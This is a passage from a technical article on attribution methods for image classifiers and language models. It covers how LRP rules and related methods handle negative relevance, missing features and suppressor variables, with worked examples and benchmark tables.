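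The experiments show a milder version of the same trade-off. For each of 1,000 images, Binder and colleagues averaged the scores over 25 noisy copies, repeated this with another 25, and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, the median distance for the squared gradient was 447 times that for z-plus and 69 times that for alpha2-beta1. Much of this difference came from the different scales of the scores. After the averages were rescaled to equal length, the ratios were 2.2 and 1.0, so alpha2-beta1 was no more stable than the squared gradient. With 100 copies per average, the ratios were 3.1 and 1.3.

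Weak negative relevance also scores better on faithfulness tests. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports results for ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness fell when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low, both of which strengthen negative relevance. For a photograph of a tricycle, the supplement presents $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ as suitable. A rule that allows negative relevance can therefore still show almost none. In the one-neuron example from the first section, $\gamma = 1{,}000$ would give the second input about −0.0007, compared with −1 under LRP-0.

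The test removes the highest-scoring features first, so it mostly checks whether the top scores mark real support for the class and is a weak check on whether the most negative scores mark real evidence against it. The result is a good reason to use a low $\beta$ or a high $\gamma$ when looking for support, but looking for evidence against a class requires a different test.

### What localisation scores reward

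Kim and colleagues provide a direct measurement of what happens when a method discards counter-evidence. Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition, resembles LRP but divides relevance among positions in a layer instead of single neurons. It first gives each position in the last convolutional layer a weight for the chosen class. They compared three ways of setting these weights:

- The raw version uses a score similar to Grad-CAM's.
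- The centred version subtracts the average score over all classes, so a position that supports the chosen class less than average gets a negative weight.
- The clamped version then sets the negative weights to zero.

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the centred version gave negative scores to regions of the competing animal, and clamping removed those scores. The table shows the results on 752 ImageNet images with outlined objects.

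| Weights | Localisation, VGG16 | Localisation, ResNet50 | Fidelity, VGG16 | Fidelity, ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Centred | 0.404 | 0.439 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Clamped | 0.561 | 0.576 | 0.069 | 0.082 |

Localisation is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's outline. Fidelity is how well the sum of the scores of 200 random pixels predicts the drop in the logit when those pixels are set to zero. Clamping raised localisation by about 0.14 to 0.16 over the centred version, while fidelity fell slightly on one network and rose slightly on the other. The clamped maps outlined objects better, but there was little sign that they described the network's behaviour more accurately.

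Removing negative weights can change a score that counts only positive relevance, probably because of the double negative seen in the whiskers example. The ratios that pass relevance down to the pixels can be negative, so a negative weight on the dog can produce positive pixel scores there, which clamping prevents.

A localisation score of this kind does not reward a heatmap for correctly showing evidence against a class. If a husky's pale eyes raise a network's "wolf" logit and lower its "husky" logit, an accurate heatmap for "husky" should mark the eyes in blue, as negative relevance. The score used by Kim and colleagues would ignore the blue. One of the scores in the study by Nam and colleagues would penalise it, because that score counts negative relevance inside the object's box as an error. Researchers who use such scores to choose methods will tend to pick ones that hide evidence against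 the class.

Kim and colleagues accurately describe the clamped result as a map of positive evidence. A user who wants to know why a class scored poorly would also need the centred version.

### Methods that separate the signs

Nam and colleagues proposed Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) to separate positive relevance (red) from negative relevance (blue). RAP assigns relevance by the size of each contribution, regardless of its sign, then subtracts an equal amount from every active input to keep the total unchanged.

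Suppose three active inputs contribute +3, −1 and 0 to a neuron with a relevance of 2. RAP first gives them 2, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5 more than the neuron's relevance. It then subtracts a third of that excess from each, leaving about +1.83, +0.33 and −0.17. The second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the neuron's output, and the third gets a negative score despite having no effect.

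Blue in a RAP heatmap therefore means little influence, not opposition to the class, so RAP can't show which features counted against the class. Marking low influence in this way does make RAP good at separating objects from backgrounds. On VGG-16, its maps matched the outlines of ImageNet objects with an average overlap of 62.2%, compared with 55.8% for z-plus and 50.9% for alpha2-beta1.

Zimmermann and Loho keep the original meaning of the signs. They rewrite a trained ReLU network $f$ as $g - h$, where $g$ and $h$ are both monotone, meaning that neither can fall when one of their inputs rises. The predictions stay the same. Each neuron gets two values, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference is its original activation. If $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the sizes of the positive and negative weights, the values in the next layer are

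$$z^+ = W^+a^+ + W^-a^-, \quad z^- = W^-a^+ + W^+a^-, \quad a^+_{\text{new}} = \max(z^+, z^-), \quad a^-_{\text{new}} = z^-.$$

In the earlier example, the dog neuron has $a^+ = 3$ from the snout and $a^- = 1$ from the whiskers. Its weight to the "cat" logit is −0.5, and the negative sign swaps the roles of the two values. The whiskers add 0.5 to the support $g$, and the snout adds 1.5 to the opposition $h$. The difference $g - h$ is still −1, but the support and the opposition are now separate.

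SplitLRP, the version of LRP that Zimmermann and Loho apply to this network, doesn't make full use of the separation. It starts only from $g$ and produces one map for the $a^+$ values and another for the $a^-$ values, which they interpret as evidence for and against the prediction. In the example, the dog neuron gets 0.5 in the second map, all of it from the whiskers. Without the whiskers, the neuron would lower the "cat" logit by 1.5 instead of 1, yet its score in the second map would be zero. Showing the snout's full effect would require another backward pass, starting from $h$.

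The total amounts of support and opposition are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to $g$ and $h$ leaves $f$ unchanged. All the weights in the new network are non-negative, so SplitLRP multiplies by non-negative matrices, which is the condition under which z-plus heatmaps lose their class information.

The published tests don't establish how well the second map works, because the SplitLRP results in the main comparison use only the first. On VGG16, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 87.1% of images for SplitLRP and at most 68.0% for LRP-gamma. On ResNet18, LRP-gamma did better, with 85.2% compared with 58.7% for SplitLRP.

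### Suppression in language models

The choice of target matters for language models too, because some of their components suppress an answer. A common test asks a model to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, copy the correct name to the output. Others, called negative name mover heads, lower its logit.

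*Layer-wise Target Propagation* traces a single token's logit back to attention heads and neurons, and gives negative name mover heads as an example of what this approach misses. The approach clearly does miss a head that suppresses a competing answer. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 2 and a head lowers the logit for "John" from 3 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Mary" rises from 27% to 73%. The logit for "Mary" hasn't changed, so an exact explanation of that logit gives the head a score of zero.

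The statement is less convincing for a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" itself. An attribution method that keeps signs should give such a head a negative score, and the paper's own experiments suggest that this often works. On 200 prompts of this kind, the method and activation patching gave the same sign to every head in Llama-3.1-8B that had a clear causal effect. Activation patching replaces a head's output and measures the effect on the model.

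In another experiment on the same task, the researchers restored the model's components in order of their scores. The probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its normal value, then fell as opposing components returned, evidently because the ranking had placed many of them late. The paper attributes the resulting loss in test score partly to explaining logits and partly to approximation errors.

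As with image classifiers, explaining the difference between two logits would reveal a head that suppresses a competitor. In the example, the head would get +2 for increasing the lead of "Mary" over "John". The paper leaves such heads to future work, and suggests either adjusting the softmax or attributing the part of the logit that the current scores don't explain. Until then, someone who removes heads with near-zero scores could remove this one, and the model would then output "John".

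## Can a heatmap show that something absent mattered?

A network can use a missing feature as evidence. Suppose a neuron supports "Irish setter" and has two inputs, a unit that responds to red coats, with a weight of +1, and a unit that responds to spaniel snouts, with a weight of −2. In a photograph of a setter, the coat unit has an activation of 3 and the snout unit an activation of 0, so the neuron's output is 3. If a spaniel snout raised the snout unit's activation to 1, the output would fall to 1. The output is therefore 2 higher because the snout is missing, but LRP-0 gives the snout unit a relevance of 0 × (−2) = 0 and assigns all the relevance to the coat unit.

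The epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules give the same result. They all distribute relevance according to each unit's contribution, and an inactive unit contributes nothing, whatever its weight. So even a rule that gives negative scores to features in the image gives a missing feature a score of zero. The flat rule gives inactive units a share, but only because it gives every input the same share. The plain gradient comes a little closer to showing that the missing snout mattered, since the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to the snout unit is −2. But the snout unit's ReLU is off, so the gradient can't pass through it to the pixels.

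Sometimes a bias, rather than another feature, keeps the neuron active. LRP-0 then assigns the relevance to the bias, so the heatmap doesn't show it. For a linear text classifier, *What is relevant in a text document?* instead splits the bias equally among the words in the document. If the classifier chooses a topic partly because certain words are missing, the words that are present receive that relevance.

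### When blank pixels receive relevance

An inactive hidden unit is always zero, but the value of a blank pixel depends on how the programmer coded the image. Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with white coded as −1 and black as 1. For a "4", LRP assigned strong positive relevance to the blank area at the top, where a stroke would have made a "9". For a "3", it marked the blank left side, where strokes would have made an "8". When they inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels, the 3s turned into 8s, so these heatmaps correctly showed that an absence mattered.

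Kindermans and colleagues found that with digits coded from 0 to 1, LRP-0 gave almost no relevance to the area outside the digit, but the plain gradient still marked the gaps in a "4". To see why the coding matters, suppose a single pixel $x$ is 0 for blank and 1 for ink, and the score is $1 - x$. The score for a blank pixel is 1, all of it from the bias. If the pixel is instead coded as $x' = 2x - 1$, the same score is $0.5 - 0.5x'$. A blank pixel then has the value −1 and contributes 0.5, although the function hasn't changed.

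Some of the special rules for the pixel layer can also score blank pixels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived one for pixels that range from $l$ to $h$. It divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-.$$

For a pixel at the lower limit, $x_i = l$, this equals $(h-l)\,|w_{ij}^-|$. A black pixel gets positive relevance exactly where a brighter one would have inhibited the neuron. But this works only for first-layer neurons that have relevance to pass on.

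The baseline has a similar effect in Integrated Gradients, which gives zero to any pixel that equals its baseline. Black pixels therefore always get zero with a black baseline, but can get a nonzero score with a grey one. DeepLIFT can register the missing snout if its reference image contains one. The snout unit's activation is then 1 lower than at the reference, and multiplying this difference of −1 by the unit's weight of −2 gives a contribution of +2. However, the user must already suspect that spaniel snouts matter to choose that reference.

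Changing the pixel coding helps little with photographs because a missing snout, unlike a missing stroke in a digit, could have been anywhere in the picture. The pixels there show grass or fur, so any relevance they receive looks like relevance for grass or fur.

### Encoded absence in two small networks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give this situation a formal definition. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in an input and 0 if it is absent, with the rest of the input $x$ unchanged. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept if

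$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0]),$$

where $f_j$ is the neuron's activation. A concept here is any family of input patterns with the same effect on the neuron, such as pictures of dog snouts.

This definition is broad enough to cover every concept that inhibits a neuron, however slightly, even if the network's decision doesn't depend on it. If fire engines happen to inhibit a setter neuron, for example, then by this definition the neuron also encodes the absence of fire engines.

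A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs a source of positive activation and a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept. Without the positive activation, the neuron would output zero whether or not the concept was present. In the setter example, the red coat provides this activation. A bias or an average over the previous layer can also provide it.

Hesse and colleagues first built a network by hand, based on a model of how fruit flies detect motion. It takes pairs of video frames as input, and its first layer has one channel for left-to-right motion and one for right-to-left motion. One output subtracts the second channel from the first, so it responds most when things move only to the right. The other output averages the two channels. Integrated Gradients explained the averaging output well, but for the subtracting output it marked only the left-to-right motion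 and did not show that right-to-left motion would have lowered the output.

The second network learned its weights from 20,000 small images. Each image contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half of the images also contained one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight on a channel that detects red and blue and a negative weight on one that detects green. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients marked the red and blue pixels. These pixels raise the output, but they appear in both classes and so don't distinguish one class from the other.

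Hesse and colleagues propose computing the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept is likely to be present. On an image with a green pixel, the attribution for the "no green pixel" output gave that pixel a negative score. On a video with motion in both directions, the attribution for the subtracting output gave the right-to-left motion a negative score. They also propose searching for inputs that minimise a unit's activation, instead of the usual maximising inputs. The search uses the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero. In both networks, the least-activating patches showed the concept whose absence the output encoded.

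These experiments used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, but LRP-0 would give the same scores in these two networks. Neither network has biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the same ReLUs active and the gradient unchanged. The average gradient along the path from zero therefore equals the gradient at the input, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input, which equals LRP-0. For other propagation rules and for networks with biases, the case against LRP depends on the argument about inactive units, not on these experiments.

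### Missing concepts in ImageNet classifiers

To look for encoded absences in larger networks, Hesse and colleagues took each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
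| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches had little effect, so pasting a square into the image can't alone explain the much larger drop caused by the least-activating patches on VGG19 and ResNet-50. The effect was smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50. In one of them, the activation was 0.45 with random patches and 0.38 with the least-activating ones. The result for the vision transformer is harder to compare because it uses the minimum over all image positions instead of the average.

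Nearly every unit showed a statistically significant effect, including all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. This is not very surprising with such a broad definition. The activations in the table are also pre-ReLU values. In VGG19, the ReLU then sets all negative values to zero, so part of the measured drop would never reach the classifier.

Hesse and colleagues also tested how inhibition affects ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches around the image's border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This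 difference better estimates the effect of inhibition alone, although the patches were chosen for a single channel.

The patches also suggest that absences may help the network rule out similar classes, which would be useful for telling dog breeds apart. One channel that supports "Border collie" responded least to patches of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. The evidence comes from three channels, each illustrated with three patches that the researchers picked by hand from eight, and the full sets also contained other concepts.

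### A shortcut based on absence

The absence of a feature can also be a shortcut that a network should not use. In a public collection of skin images, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this artificially by adding such a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A network trained on these images can learn to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign and its absence as evidence that the lesion is malignant.

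A common remedy is to penalise attribution to the patch during training. The usual penalty covers only the correct class, here the "benign" output. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for the "malignant" output on the same benign images. The table gives average accuracy over the two classes.

| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
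| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With the usual penalty, the network still called most malignant lesions with a patch benign and classified only 17% of them correctly. The patch had negative relevance for the "malignant" output, which a heatmap for the correct class of a benign image would not have shown. The second penalty raised accuracy on these images to 43%. The three methods ranked in the same order when only half the training images had the bias, and when a vision transformer replaced the original network.

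Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, because its accuracy of 0.81 on images without patches matches that of a network trained on unbiased data. The results for malignant lesions suggest that some bias remains, since the network recognised 88% of them without a patch but only 43% with one. Part of that gap may arise because any unfamiliar object disturbs the network. The researchers don't report how the network trained on unbiased data handles patches, which would separate the two effects.

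### Limits of using other images

A negative score on an image of another class does not prove that the network encodes an absence, because attributions are noisy. In the skin experiment, malignant images without a patch already had an average negative attribution of 927, and adding the patch raised it to 1,469. The increase is clear, but a user who saw only the second figure might have thought the patch accounted for all 1,469.

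The computation required also grows with the number of classes. With two classes, the extra attribution roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes on all 50,000 validation images would take 50 million heatmaps. To reduce the computation, Hesse and colleagues tried using only the images that contain a channel's ten least-activating patches. These images had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random images.

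With LRP, this approach depends on the choice of rule. Z-plus drops negative contributions, so a composite rule with z-plus in the convolutional layers can reveal inhibition only in the layers above them. The class's logit may also be negative on images of other classes, and some rules then reverse the signs of the relevance scores. In the earlier example with contributions of +3 and −4, alpha2-beta1 gives −2 to the input that raised the logit and +1 to the input that lowered it.

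Even a correct result is about the class in general. It can show that spaniel snouts lower the "Irish setter" logit, but not how much their absence mattered for a particular photograph, which also lacks thousands of other things.

### Pertinent negatives

An older method, from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), looks for the missing features that matter for a single input. The idea comes from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Sputum and chills are called pertinent negatives because the diagnosis would change if they were present.

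For a neural network, the method searches for the smallest addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that changes the predicted class:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f(x_0,\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2.$$

The term $f$ is large when the original class scores well above all others. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to penalise unrealistic results. The search may only add to the input.

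On handwritten digits, the method explained a "3" partly by the absence of a short line at the top that would have made it a "5". The LRP heatmaps for the same digits left the background neutral, so they did not show that this line was missing. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the additions changed the class in every case, but the search is designed to do this. In their more informative test on company invoices, experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives for 45 invoices. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the supplier was not in a high-risk country.

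In both applications, absence has a clear meaning. A warning sign on an invoice either occurs or doesn't, and a black pixel in a digit image means there is no ink. In a colour photograph, however, black may be part of the object, as Hesse and colleagues point out. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, describe a related problem with the earlier method, which some of them had helped develop. If the background is brighter than the object, the method can "add" brightness until the object disappears.

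They therefore defined addition in terms of concepts. Separate functions measure attributes such as make-up or high cheekbones, and the search penalises any decrease in them. A generative model keeps the altered image realistic. The method explained why one face was classified as unsmiling by the absence of high cheekbones. It explained why one lesion was classified as melanoma by its lack of a rounder shape, which would have changed the classification to a harmless mole. But the explanations can include only the listed attributes, and the search can still remove things despite the penalty. In one example, it changed the classification from "female" to "male" partly by removing the person's fringe.

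*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, an altered input that gets a different prediction. General counterfactual methods may replace one thing with another, which makes the effect of an absence hard to isolate. On the green-pixel network, Hesse and colleagues tested a method that swaps patches between two images. It correctly identified the green pixel but couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

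## Why do these methods fail on simple linear data?

A linear model with two inputs is a useful test of attribution methods because we can work out what it does, whereas we don't know the correct heatmap for a photograph. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses such a model to argue that LRP and several related methods give wrong explanations even in the simplest case.

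The target $y$ is a number between −1 and 1, and $e$ is random noise unrelated to it. The model receives two inputs,

$$x_1 = y + e, \qquad x_2 = e,$$

and computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. The second input contains no information about the target, but the model needs it to remove the noise from the first.

Suppose $y = 1$. If $e = 2$, the input is (3, 2) and LRP-0 gives (3, −2), so the second input looks like strong evidence against the output. If $e = -2$, the input is (−1, −2) and LRP-0 gives (−1, +2), so the second input looks like strong support. Only the noise has changed, and the target and output are the same in both cases. By the standard of Kindermans and colleagues, the attribution should be (1, 0) both times, because only the first input contains the signal.

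The other propagation rules don't meet this standard either:

| Rule | Input (3, 2) | Input (−1, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | (3, −2) | (−1, +2) |
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | (2, −1.33) | (−0.67, +1.33) |
| Alpha2-beta1 | (2, −1) | (−1, +2) |
| Z-plus | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Critics' standard | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Z-plus is right for the first input, but for the second it assigns all the relevance to the variable that contains only noise. Z-plus is meant for non-negative inputs, such as the activations of ReLU neurons, but it can also fail when both inputs are positive. Suppose the second sensor records $5 - e$ instead of $e$, so the model becomes $x_1 + x_2 - 5$. For $y = 1$ and $e = 2$, both inputs are 3 and z-plus gives (0.5, 0.5). In the original model, it is right for (3, 2) only because the noise variable has a negative weight.

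Related methods have the same problem. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as LRP-0 here. The gradient is (1, −1) for every input, and Guided Backpropagation and Deconv reduce to the gradient in a linear model.

### Why the noise doesn't cancel in the backward pass

The input is the sum of a signal $s = (y, 0)$ and a distractor $d = (e, e)$. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the inputs by its weights $w = (1, -1)$ and adds the results, so the distractor contributes $e - e = 0$. LRP-0 does the same multiplication but keeps the products separate:

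$$(w_1x_1,\; w_2x_2) = (y, 0) + (e, -e).$$

The two distractor terms still sum to zero, so relevance is conserved, but each term counts toward its own input's score. The second input's score is always $-e$, so its size depends only on the noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the signal, the score is also ten times as large as the signal.

This can happen at every layer of a deep network. Kindermans and colleagues think it makes LRP-0 heatmaps look noisy. Other researchers attribute the noise to gradient shattering, and both explanations could be true.

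The general rule in Deep Taylor Decomposition subtracts a reference point from the input before dividing the relevance. LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point of zero, so it treats the whole input as signal. If the reference point were the distractor, (2, 2), the remainder would be (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), and the same formula would give the critics' answer. But a user who sees only (3, 2) doesn't know which part is the distractor.

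### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues had described the underlying distinction between filters and patterns in 2014, in work on brain imaging. A linear model's weights are a filter, which extracts the target from the data. The pattern is how the inputs change when the target changes. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

The filter depends heavily on the distractor. If the second sensor recorded the noise at double strength, the right filter would be (1, −0.5). If it recorded the noise with the opposite sign, the right filter would be (1, 1). The pattern would be (1, 0) in every case. A large weight may therefore reflect the noise more than the target.

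Even the weights and the input together are not enough to find the pattern. Consider a second dataset in which

$$x_1 = 0.5y + e, \qquad x_2 = -0.5y + e.$$

The same model, $x_1 - x_2$, recovers $y$ here too. For $y = 1$ and $e = 2.5$, the input is again (3, 2), so any method that uses only the model and the input must give the same explanation as in the first example. But $x_2$ now contains half of the signal, so by the critics' standard the answer should be (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0). No propagation rule based only on weights and activations can therefore be right about both datasets.

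The missing information is how the inputs vary together. Write $\hat{y} = w^\top x$ for the model's output, and estimate the signal as $a\hat{y}$, where $a$ is the unknown pattern. If the estimate is good, what remains of the input, $x - a\hat{y}$, should have no covariance with the output. This requires $\mathrm{cov}[x, \hat{y}] = a\,\mathrm{var}[\hat{y}]$. Since $\mathrm{cov}[x, \hat{y}] = \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w$ and $\mathrm{var}[\hat{y}] = w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w$, the pattern is

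$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w}.$$

If the target has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the original example gives

$$\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = \begin{pmatrix} v+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} v \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^\top\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = v,$$

so $a = (1, 0)$ however strong the noise is. Multiplying each entry by its weight and by the output gives the attribution $(y, 0)$.

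The filter and the pattern differ because the noise in the two inputs is correlated. If each input had independent noise of equal strength, subtracting one from the other would remove none of it, and the best filter would point in the same direction as the pattern. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so image classifiers probably cancel a good deal of shared noise.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, one neuron at a time. They subtracted an estimate of the signal from each neuron's input and measured how well they could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were not much better than random directions, while estimates based on patterns learned from data removed far more of the information about the output. This suggests that the weights of a real network, like those in the two-input example,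 are a poor guide to the signal.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It is useless for predicting the target on its own but becomes informative once $x_1$ is known. For instance, if $x_1 = 3$, then $x_2 = 2$ implies that $y = 1$.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. An attribution method may then give sex a high score, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. A doctor who knows that it doesn't might instead distrust a model that is working well.

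The model does use the suppressor, so whether giving it a score is an error depends on what the heatmap is supposed to explain. The critics assume that users will take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the target. They therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

### Linear images with a known answer

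Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods against this requirement using generated images of 8×8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Every pixel also had correlated background noise. No pixel in the right half was associated with the class, so any relevance there counted as a false positive.

They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. For LRP, they tested LRP-0 and alpha2-beta1, along with Deep Taylor Decomposition. They took the absolute value of every score and measured how well the scores separated informative pixels from the rest. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen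 uninformative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Both LRP rules performed moderately. In heatmaps averaged over many images from one dataset, LRP gave the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, about as much relevance as the upper left, and much more than the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor. Several popular methods that don't use the network's internal structure did worse. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. When Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left signal, so that the distractor affected every informative pixel, the other methods assigned even more relevance to suppressors.

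On linear data, the pattern methods succeed partly because they measure the covariance between each pixel and the model's output, which is nearly the same as the association that the test uses to define a correct answer. But they reveal little about individual images. For a linear model, PatternAttribution multiplies a fixed map by the output, so two images with the same output get identical heatmaps. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the heatmaps for single images closely matched the average map and barely resembled the images.

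### What the algebra shows for other methods

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced simulation with exact formulas. They used two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and two inputs. The first input is $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and the second is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$. The correlation between the two noises is $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier are

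$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The second weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. In one of the paper's settings, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative input.

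The analysis covers LRP only through the general formula of Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose result depends on the reference point. Applying LRP-0 directly gives the suppressor a score of $-\alpha c (s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. Wilming and colleagues derive the same expression for the version of SHAP that treats features as independent. SHAP averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to the suppressor.

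Four approaches gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero: the linear pattern, two methods based on the model's average output for each value of a feature, and one way of calculating Shapley values from correlations with the target. All four use the distribution of the data, but that alone isn't enough. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the inputs still gave the suppressor a non-zero score, which depended on the value of the other input.

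The analysis also matters for faithfulness tests, which many of the comparisons in earlier sections relied on. Wilming and colleagues treated the simplest such test as an attribution method in its own right. It sets one weight to zero and measures how much the expected squared error rises. For the suppressor the rise is $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, which is about 0.25 in the setting above, compared with 1.02 for the informative input. A heatmap that gives the suppressor zero is therefore correct by the critics' standard but wrong by the faithfulness test. Such tests can't settle the dispute over suppressors because they are based on the assumption that whatever the model uses is important.

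### Non-linear images

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the tests to problems that a linear model can't solve. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds in 64×64 images and made 40,000 images for each combination of problem and background. In the linear problem, images of one class had a T in one corner, and images of the other class had an L in the opposite corner. In a second problem, the shapes altered the background by multiplication instead of addition. In the "XOR" problem, every image contained both shapes, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). In the "rigid" problem, each image contained one shape, which could appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.

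The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it correlates the pixels under a shape with those around it, so a network can use the surrounding pixels to estimate and subtract the background. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a network of dense layers and a convolutional network. They ran LRP with a software package's default settings and don't name the rule. They scored each heatmap by the share of its total relevance that fell on the shapes, and by how far the relevance would have to move to match them.

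In most cases, smoothed backgrounds led to worse heatmaps than independent noise. The effect was strongest in the rigid problem, where much more relevance fell outside the shapes. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could have very different heatmaps. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector did better than nearly every attribution method in the rigid and XOR problems.

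The edge detector did well partly because the test images, with sharp-edged shapes on a smooth background, are ideal for it. Even so, a method with access to the network should be able to match a filter that doesn't use it. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear problem and were the best in the XOR problem, where the shapes never moved. They did worse in the rigid problem, where a shape can appear anywhere and so has no fixed location to learn. This is to be expected if they mainly reproduce the average structure of the training data.

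### Watermarks and lightness

Suppressors are only one possible reason irrelevant features receive relevance. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested four explanations for a heatmap that marks a watermark. The watermark may help predict the class, the network may use it as a suppressor, it may be new to the network, or it may simply stand out.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared at a fixed position in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced set it appeared in half of each, and the third set had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC for telling cats from dogs.

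| Training set | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on the confounded set clearly relied on the watermark, because they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on the balanced set did about equally well on every test.

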